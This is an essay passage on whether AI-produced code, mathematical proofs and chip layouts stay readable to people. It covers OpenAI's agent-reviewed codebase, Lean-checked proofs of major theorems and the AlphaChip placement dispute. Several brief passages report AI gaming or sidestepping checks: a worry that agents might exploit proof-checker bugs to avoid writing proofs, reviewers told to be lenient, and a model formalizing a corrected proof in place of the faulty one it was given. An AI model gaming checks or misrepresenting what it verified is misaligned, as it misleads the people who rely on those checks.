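At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team allows human review but doesn't require it. Codex checks its own changes, has other agents review them and revises until they approve. Agents can start the application, reproduce a bug and record videos before and after the repair. Custom checks enforce naming rules, file size limits and a fixed order of layers within each part of the program, so that user interface code can use the underlying data types but not the other way round.

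In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says most human review now happens after a change is merged, because the team's attention is the one resource it can't buy more of. At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment from the reviewing agents, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards accepting changes and let the coding agent dispute their comments. These instructions had a practical purpose, but they also show how the need for speed can make automated reviewers more lenient.

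Lopopolo writes that the team's repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility" and that its code doesn't always match human tastes in style. But most of the team's methods would help people too. The team prefers well-known, stable technologies, keeps design decisions in the repository and gives agents a short guide to where everything is. Lopopolo compares this to making a codebase easy for new employees to navigate. In one case the agents replaced an outside library with a small function of their own, partly because they could then inspect and test all of the code.

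Keeping the code in this state took effort because Codex copied poor patterns already in the repository, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now look for violations and propose corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This is encouraging evidence that legibility for machines overlaps with legibility for people, but no outside engineer has tested how quickly a newcomer can understand the result. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over several years.

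### What maintainers accept

Maintainers of established projects have a direct interest in legibility because they have to maintain the code they accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. The result does not show how many rejections were due to poor legibility, because maintainers can also reject a change for other reasons.

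Maintainers accept AI-written code more often in ordinary use than in METR's study. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code, according to an earlier count cited by He and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report that many of these needed human revision. A person had also chosen to submit each one, whereas nobody screened out the agents' weaker attempts in METR's study. The contrast suggests that people still do much of the work of making AI-written code acceptable.

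AI developers can now compete on that work through FrontierCode, a benchmark launched in 2026 by Cognition, the company behind Devin. It tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists correctness, style, test quality and restraint in what the agent changes among the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a marking scheme that a maintainer of the project writes. Cognition released version 2.0 in October. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1 per cent, the highest in its comparison.

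The reward in Clark and colleagues' experiment had no term for the reader's effort. Marks for style and project conventions add something close to such a term if developers train their models to score well on them. A model could still learn to follow a project's conventions while writing code that is hard to understand. But a company that sells a coding agent expects customers to care about more than passing tests, which is a sign of demand for these qualities.

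### Selection or volume

These records show that competition pushes people to read less of the code. Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI team built its product in about a tenth of the time that writing by hand would have taken. The team cut back human review because it was the bottleneck. Evidence that competition favours unreadable code is much weaker. Liu and colleagues' data contain 2.6 times as many AI commits under three months old as commits six to nine months old, but the newer commits have only about 5 per cent more problems each, so the growth in the stock of problems is almost entirely due to the larger number of commits.

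Code complexity rose 9 per cent after projects adopted Cursor, but selection need not be the cause. In the Price equation, the rise belongs mainly to the second term, which covers changes made as people pass code on. The first term covers selection, which would require complex code to leave more successors than simple code. The study doesn't measure whether it does. Adopters also gained speed, which might have helped them displace other projects, but most of that gain had gone after two months.

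Liu and colleagues followed only the lines that their tools had flagged. Also following the unflagged lines from the same commits could provide a more direct test. If flagged lines disappeared sooner, maintenance would be removing the less readable code. If they lasted longer, the result would be harder to interpret, because a line can survive for years because nobody understands it well enough to delete it. Counting how often developers copy or build on each kind of line would help separate useful code from code that people are afraid to change.

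## Case histories of machine-made proofs

A computer can prove that a mathematical statement is true without showing why. For example, if every pair of six points is joined by a line, and each of the 15 lines is coloured red or blue, three of the points will always form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. A computer can confirm this in a fraction of a second by checking the 20 triangles in each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible colourings.

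A person can reach the same conclusion with a pigeonhole argument. Five lines leave any point A, and with only two colours, at least three of them must match. Suppose the lines to B, C and D are red. If BC, BD or CD is also red, it completes a red triangle with A. Otherwise, BCD is a blue triangle.

Search and argument both prove the six-point case, but only the argument carries over to larger ones. Suppose every pair of 17 points is joined by a line in one of three colours. Sixteen lines leave any point A, and at least six of them must share a colour, say red, since five of each would make only 15. If a red line joins two of the six points at the far ends, it completes a red triangle. If not, the lines among those six points use only two colours, and the six-point case guarantees a triangle of one colour. A search would have to go through 3¹³⁶ colourings, nearly 8 × 10⁶⁴, which no computer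 could finish.

### What Lean's kernel checks

In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. To prove "if A and B are true, then A is true", one writes a function that takes a proof of A paired with a proof of B and returns the proof of A. The kernel works through the function by fixed rules and checks that the result has the right type. It handles a proof of several million lines the same way.

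The small kernel that checks Lean proofs can itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a spike of bugs in the kernel and similar checkers in 2026 because AI models had become good at looking for them. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, so a bug in one need not affect the others. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

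A person still has to read the theorem's statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because no proof of the statement will compile. An error that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If someone correctly limited a, b and c to positive numbers but typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, a proof could compile, but it would cover only a case that Fermat had already proved.

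The reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement, which may run to thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement fits on a few lines but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He writes that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof would not reveal a spurious extra entry, because every simple group would still be on the list.

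### Valid proofs of a different theorem

In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a version of Problem 124 from a public list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerned writing all large numbers as sums of powers of certain bases, and the list's version allowed the zeroth power, which is 1. The 1996 paper behind the problem had also asked about sums without the zeroth power, which is the much harder question that specialists cared about. Aristotle's proof was correct but left that question open.

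OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 consisted of 722 papers, and by the count on Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the paper, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

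A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without checking the written argument it was meant to translate, so a reader who relies on it may accept a faulty argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean proof compiled.

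The three mathematicians found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On September 8 the company announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on it. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution F̃ of an auxiliary equation by the function F on its right-hand side. In the paper the bound is

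‖F̃‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

where ‖·‖ₘ measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order m. The closest result in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4, because it adds up a different series. This is a weaker bound that requires control of one more derivative. It was evidently enough for the final theorem, which Lean accepted. But the check doesn't cover the stronger bound in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether that bound is correct.

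### Computer proofs before language models

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, then used a computer to confirm that none of these can occur in such a counterexample. People can follow the strategy but not the whole check. Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a simpler version with 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier certified the theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, but neither produced a proof that a person could check unaided.

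A later proof, of the Kepler conjecture, came closer to being readable. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* eventually reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it but couldn't certify every calculation. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, and wrote a book that lays out the argument for both people and the proof checker, though the computations remained unreadable. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines.

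The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether one can colour the whole numbers in two colours so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes and contains no explanation of why the limit falls there. No readable proof followed in the next few years.

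None of these proofs displaced a readable proof, because nobody had found any. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the first two problems by ordinary means and failed, so the realistic alternative was no proof at all.

### Formal versions of proofs people already had

Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing is a different case because the readable proof came first. In 2016 she proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions, and soon afterwards she and her collaborators did the same for 24. The eight-dimensional paper is short for the subject, and specialists admired its ideas. In March 2026 the company Math Inc announced AI-written Lean versions of both results. The 24-dimensional version ran to about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000.

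So roughly three-fifths of the code was unnecessary. This matters little to someone who wants to understand the theorem, because Viazovska's papers remain the best explanation. They are to the Lean code what source code is to a compiler's output, although no tool guarantees that the Lean code follows the same argument. The excess matters more to people who want to build on the formal version. Mathlib, Lean's main library, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, and its value depends on people being able to find and reuse them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a hurried attempt to formalize everything would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. All seven of them work on formalization and support it when it is done well.

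Speed has changed more than anything else. The Kepler project produced about 100 lines per person per day, assuming 250 working days a year. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on September 4, took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, or more than a million a day. The table shows how long one person would need to read such proofs at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

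| Formal work | Lines | Reading time | Readable argument behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, after pruning | 200,000 | 14 weeks | Yes |
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | 8 months | For the strategy, not the computations |
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 3.5 years | Yes, mostly textbook mathematics |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 years | Yes, from the 1990s |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | 24 years | No |

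### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, in the last row of the table, is the clearest case of a major theorem that people know to be true but cannot explain. It says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof consisting only of Lean code on November 20, 2026, after months of work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge called the attempt an "unreadable travesty of slop".

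Mathematicians certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools matched the theorem against the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted long before the proof existed. The checks ran on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

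People have been able to read the statements closely. The release also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of these results, so Alpöge's release supplied its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and shows how much depends on one symbol. They apply to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some L-functions contain factors of the form

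1 − χ(p)p⁻ˢ, with p prime and |χ(p)| = 1

Such a factor is zero only when |pˢ| = 1, which means s has real part 0. These zeros exist, and they would refute the hypothesis if the statement used "greater than or equal to 0".

How the proof works is much less clear. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) says a very early analysis suggests that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a web of deep links between number theory and symmetry. Of three results announced that day, Tao ranks this one last for how well people have "digested" it. The first is a proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which people can read and Lean has checked. The second is a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that Navier–Stokes flows can break down without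 any outside force. Its strategy is broadly clear, but the paper still needs rewriting. All three relied heavily on AI, so using AI doesn't by itself determine whether a proof is readable.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalized hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The draft was open to this kind of criticism because people could read it, but of the two proofs, mathematicians could rely only on the unreadable one.

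Number theorists can also use the theorem before anyone has understood its proof. Many published results that assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. One of them is that a number n is prime if it passes a simple check for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians have had another fast and certain test for primes since 2002.

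### Four-dimensional spheres and two other results

In the latest case, the proof that was checked is not the one people can follow best. Six papers by an internal OpenAI model, dated December 4, disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct exotic spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs the points of two lines continuously in both directions. The reverse map, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. The two lines can still be matched smoothly by y = x, but no pairing between an exotic sphere and the ordinary sphere is smooth in both directions.

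The lead paper distinguishes the exotic spheres from the ordinary one using a method that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is delighted to see the programme succeed but notes that this proof isn't in Lean yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The proof that Lean has checked uses a different method, which counts objects called monopoles. It establishes that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but it doesn't cover the papers' further claims, such as that there are infinitely many.

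Morrison has started a public project to formalize the lead proof and invited others to work on it with their AI systems. The papers total about 465 pages, and *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes them as raw material without much polish. The papers were only one day old, so few people had had time to read them.

Two other results of the autumn came in both written and formal versions. According to OpenAI's October post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18 and put the proof into Lean the next day. The company published both versions on October 26. A machine had therefore certified the proof a week before outside readers received it, so reading it could help them understand the result but add hardly any certainty that it was correct.

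On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for large determinants, and the theorem shows that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for permanents. Both proofs have Lean versions. Readers can also compare the two written arguments, which helps if one is clearer than the other.

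### Understanding as the product

Whether any of this is a loss depends on what mathematics is for. William Thurston argued in the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that theorems are a means to it. Thurston had learned this partly from experience. After he proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, other mathematicians left the subject within a few years. They believed little remained to be done, and the papers recorded the results but not the thinking behind them. No computer was involved, so correct but poorly explained proofs can drive mathematicians out of a field even when people write them.

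Tao raised a similar worry about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a proof would hardly change the work of engineers and weather forecasters, who already know from practice what the equations can and can't do. He saw the problem as valuable because attempts to solve it could lead to further advances, and a solution mainly by AI might "contaminate" it as a source of them. This is plausible, but the events of November count partly against it. Within about ten weeks of the first announcement, people and AI had together produced stronger results, one of them in readable form.

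The mathematician David Bessis complains more broadly that AI-written Lean proofs contain few abstractions that people can use elsewhere. He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, one that people can follow, like Mathlib, and another, which he calls "Mathslop", of results that are certainly true but that no one has ever understood. The pruning of Math Inc's code is some evidence for this view, and the Riemann proof is better evidence, but neither shows that the second layer must stay as it is.

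Some mathematicians hope that AI will explain proofs as well as produce them. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed on Mastodon a computer scientist's impression that most of OpenAI's papers from that month were hard to read even for experts. A colleague had then asked Claude for a better version of one paper and received it. If one request was enough, the original was hard to read because nobody had put in the effort to make it clear, rather than because of the proof itself. This resembles the laboratory finding that a second model can make a solution readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

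The 250,000-page version of the Riemann proof limits that hope, at least for now. Translating the proof into prose removed the unfamiliar notation but didn't make it shorter. To write a useful account, someone would have to find a short argument inside the long one, and nobody knows whether one exists. The triangle puzzle had such an argument, but the Pythagorean triples problem may not. Aaronson, quoted by Torres, expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years.

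Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal is less willing to separate knowledge from understanding. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he believes theorems that Lean has checked, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority and wouldn't claim to know they are true without having studied them. By this standard most mathematicians don't know most of mathematics, since they rely daily on theorems they have never worked through. Those theorems differ from the Lean-checked ones in that a colleague has usually worked through them and can answer questions.

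### What earns credit

Mathematicians get most of their credit for being first, and in the Navier–Stokes case readers visibly lost out because of it. Tao (2026) reported on September 8 that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks rewriting AI-assisted arguments about related equations into an acceptable form, but "external events" made them publish far earlier than planned. The event was OpenAI's announcement. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the two mathematicians suspect their own work, done partly with OpenAI's Codex, may have influenced the company's result without credit. Vakil likewise posted Masullo's draft a year earlier than planned.

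In both cases a race left people less time to make a proof readable, which is direct evidence for the pressure that the selection argument describes. This evidence is limited to drafts, however, and Alpöge and Buckmaster produced a readable paper once they had secured priority, so the race may have only delayed readability. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding.

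Journal publication used to slow this race because referees had to be able to read the papers. OpenAI avoided refereeing in October by putting its 722 papers in its own public repository. Friedman says its models worked on each result for an average of three hours. A referee who spent one working week on each paper would need about 15 years to review them all. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been removed after a sign error came to light.

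OpenAI also named itself as the sole author, which Friedman calls highly unusual in mathematics. The preprint server arXiv has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author and that the people who sign a paper are responsible for all of it. Such a rule ensures that readers have someone to ask about a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any clearer. Tao makes this point about the Riemann proof, whose code Alpöge can help others understand.

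Benchmarks reward correct results even more narrowly. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives AI systems 68 open problems with a budget of $300 for each, and accepts only a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other systems scored zero. The design is fair and easy to grade. It also corrects a bias that Tao has described, in which companies announce their successes but not their failures. But a 50-line proof that a student could follow gets the same mark as a five-million-line proof that nobody could follow.

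Readability mattered more in First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026. They chose ten questions from their own unpublished research and asked for proofs that met the standards of rigour and scholarship in published mathematics. Experts had to read the answers to judge them, so an impenetrable proof was at a disadvantage. The effort this reading takes also keeps such contests small.

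In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical films, argues that proofs earned credit because they used to be a good sign of understanding, and that they no longer are. He proposes that mathematicians give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to solving an open problem. A readable account of the Riemann proof would be an obvious first candidate. But no kernel can check whether an explanation is compelling. Departments and prize committees would need expert readers to decide, and those experts already have more proofs than they can read.

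## Manufactured chips and disputed design benchmarks

Engineers stopped reading the layouts of digital chips decades ago, when software took over placing and wiring the components on most of them. They lost little, because software generates the layout from RTL code, much as a compiler generates machine code, and engineers can still read the RTL. The loss would be serious only if machines also removed the readable levels of the design above the layout. That has happened in some experimental radio chips, but there is little sign of it in digital ones.

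### From RTL to layout

Suppose the RTL describes a two-bit counter that goes up by one at each clock tick while a signal e is on. Synthesis software gives the counter two storage elements, c₁ and c₀, and finds gates that compute their next values:

next c₀ = c₀ ⊕ e

next c₁ = c₁ ⊕ (c₀ ∧ e)

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An engineer can follow two lines of this, but in a large design the software also shares gates between functions and rearranges logic to save time or space, which makes the result very hard to read.

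Physical design comes next. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence in which the tools first position the macros, which are large blocks such as memories. They then place the standard cells (small ready-made gates), build a tree of wires that carries the clock signal to every storage element, route the remaining wires and make final adjustments. One of the paper's test designs has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. At ten seconds a cell, a full-time reader would need about three and a half years to read them all, and would learn little about what the chip does.

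### AlphaChip and its critics

Researchers have studied macro placement for over half a century. In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie announced in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could do it in under six hours, with layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the method AlphaChip. It divides the chip into a grid and puts down one macro at a time. When the last one is in place, a simpler method positions clusters of standard cells, and a formula scores the whole layout:

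cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

A lower cost gives a higher reward. All three terms are quick estimates used in place of the real measures, which engineers get only after hours of placing and routing. Cheng and colleagues used these weights on advice from Google engineers. The system receives its score only after placing every macro, so it needs a great many attempts, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out.

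The main competing method is simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. It starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score, and keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At a starting temperature of 0.005, it accepts a change that worsens the score by 0.005 about 37 per cent of the time, and by the end it accepts almost none. Accepting bad changes early helps it escape from mediocre layouts.

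A 2022 study inside Google concluded that well-implemented annealing beat the *Nature* method. Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method from outside Google and found that human experts and annealing did better in most of its cases, Communications of the ACM reported. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the two evaluations and added that commercial software also outperformed Google's system. The peer-reviewed version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, says the *Nature* paper withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Markov has an interest in the dispute because he worked for Synopsys, a competitor, and Kahng had supervised his doctorate, as Data Center Dynamics notes in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform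 AlphaChip*.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had never run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the San Diego group had skipped the pre-training, in which the system trains on other chips first, and had used too little computing power. They added that some of the group's runs might not have finished training, and that its test designs used older manufacturing technologies than Google's.

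These were reasonable objections, and Cheng and colleagues answered most of them in a November 2025 update to their paper. They started from the weights Google released in August 2024, which had been trained on 20 blocks of Google's own chips. They doubled the suggested number of training rounds and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published reference result on Google's one public test design, so they were evidently running it properly. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometre technology.

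| Who placed the macros | Score by the cost formula | Wiring | Power | Total lateness of signals | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

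Lower is better in every column. The human layout has the worst formula score but the least lateness, so a system trained on the formula would learn to avoid layouts like it. The formula did little better on a smaller processor. Across 30 good layouts, the rank correlation between the score and total lateness was only 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Annealing needed less wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and technology. AlphaChip had less total lateness in five of the nine, based on the values in the paper's table, though the count in the text is six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the larger designs.

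On public designs, the evidence favours the older methods. It doesn't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips, because nobody outside Google has the designs. Goldie and colleagues say that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses it in chips across the business. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* says it was used on four generations of Google's AI processors, but Sequoia has invested in the company that Goldie and Mirhoseini now run. Repeated use suggests that the method is at least good enough for Google, but doesn't show that it beats a commercial tool. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, asks why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself. As of November 2025, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction, and neither the code nor the data was fully available.

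AlphaChip, annealing and Cadence's tool all take the same list of gates and return positions for the blocks. AlphaChip's positions are no harder to read than the others, so the dispute is not about legibility. Outsiders did struggle to check AlphaChip's method, and much of the difficulty came from Google's choice to release two key components only in compiled form. Cheng and colleagues had to work out what those components did. Training was also erratic. On the same machine, with the same design and the same random seed, one run succeeded and another failed, whereas the annealing program gives identical results every time.

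### Proving that the gates match the source

Whichever tool placed the gates, engineers can check that they still do what the RTL describes without reading them. Suppose the RTL specifies y = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), where ∨ means "or", and the optimized circuit computes z = a ∧ (b ∨ c), which needs one gate fewer. An equivalence checker joins the two into a single circuit, called a miter, that feeds both the same inputs and outputs

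d = y ⊕ z

A solver then looks for inputs that make d equal 1. None exist, because both circuits give 0 when a is 0 and b ∨ c when a is 1, so the circuits are equivalent. If they weren't, the solver would return inputs for which their outputs differ.

Reasoning like this replaces an impractical amount of testing. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Nvidia already uses AI to design arithmetic circuits, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The readable source for such an adder can be as short as "a + b", however strange its gates look.

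Checking circuits with memory takes more care. If each storage element in one version has a partner in the other, the checker only has to show that matching stored values always lead to matching outputs and matching next values. When optimization has moved or merged the storage elements, tools may instead compare the two versions over a limited number of clock ticks. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written chip designs, uses this kind of check, which covers every possible input but only up to a set number of ticks. A 32-bit counter that misbehaved only on reaching its maximum would pass a check of 100 ticks, and on a chip running at one gigahertz the fault would appear after about 4.3 seconds.

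Multipliers are difficult for ordinary solvers, so some checkers treat them as algebra. For two bits a and b, the carry is ab and the sum bit is a + b − 2ab. The carry counts double, and

2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − (a + b) = 0

so these two outputs correctly represent a + b. A checker does the same for a whole multiplier, subtracting the intended result from what the gates compute and simplifying until it reaches zero or gets stuck.

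*RTLREX* (2026) uses both kinds of proof to recover readable RTL from gates alone. A language model proposes the RTL, and the system tests it against the original circuit, feeds any mismatches back to the model, and finally tries to prove the two equivalent. If it can't, it reports the result as unknown. A successful proof shows that the recovered code matches the circuit's behavior, which makes it much more reliable than an ordinary post-hoc explanation. The proof doesn't guarantee that the code explains the circuit well, since a bare transcription of the gates would also be equivalent. Still, the method can make an unreadable digital circuit readable after it has been designed.

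### RTL written by AI

Language models write RTL in the same languages that engineers use, so engineers can still read it even when no person wrote it. *FormalRTL* (2026) also keeps a readable description at a higher level, a reference program in software that engineers supply. Several AI agents plan and write the RTL, and an equivalence checker compares it with the reference program. When the two differ, the agents use the failing example to find the mistake. The method has handled tasks of more than 1,000 lines.

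The resulting circuits were typically larger and slower than hand-optimized ones. This weakens the selection argument, which requires the machine's version to perform better. AI-written RTL is attractive because engineers can quickly get a correct first version, which they can then read and improve.

Most evidence on AI-written RTL comes from much smaller tasks. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) reports that VerilogEval, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has 156 designs averaging 16 lines. In RTL-Repo, which draws on real projects, 78 per cent of entries have five lines or fewer. *Veri-Sure* (2026) warns that a model can do well on VerilogEval and still mishandle the timing and rare cases that matter in real products, and adds 53 harder tasks, including communication protocols and buffers. All these tests score whether the circuit works, and none measures whether a colleague could maintain the RTL.

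AI cannot yet replace formal checking tools either. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether two pieces of RTL are equivalent and is right 68.1 per cent of the time. That is not accurate enough to approve a chip that will cost millions to manufacture. The survey finds it more common for AI to write the RTL and a formal tool to check it.

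An equivalence proof is useless if the reference is wrong, and it doesn't cover whether signals arrive on time or the chip overheats, which engineers check separately. If one model wrote both the reference and the RTL, the proof would show only that they agree, so somebody still has to read the reference. The method doesn't work for analogue and radio circuits, which have no RTL to compare with a reference. Their behaviour depends on continuous voltages and the exact shape of the metal.

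### Circuits shaped by evolution

The best-known cautionary example of hardware without a readable source is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved in 1996. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock to time them (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). A single 1,800-bit string determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. A program loaded 50 such strings onto the chip in turn and scored each by how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the tones. Strings with better scores had more offspring, and each offspring received two or three random changes.

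After two to three weeks the circuit worked, and it needed only 32 cells. Thompson found them by fixing cells at constant values until the behaviour changed. A few of these cells had no wired path to the output. They probably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers try to suppress.

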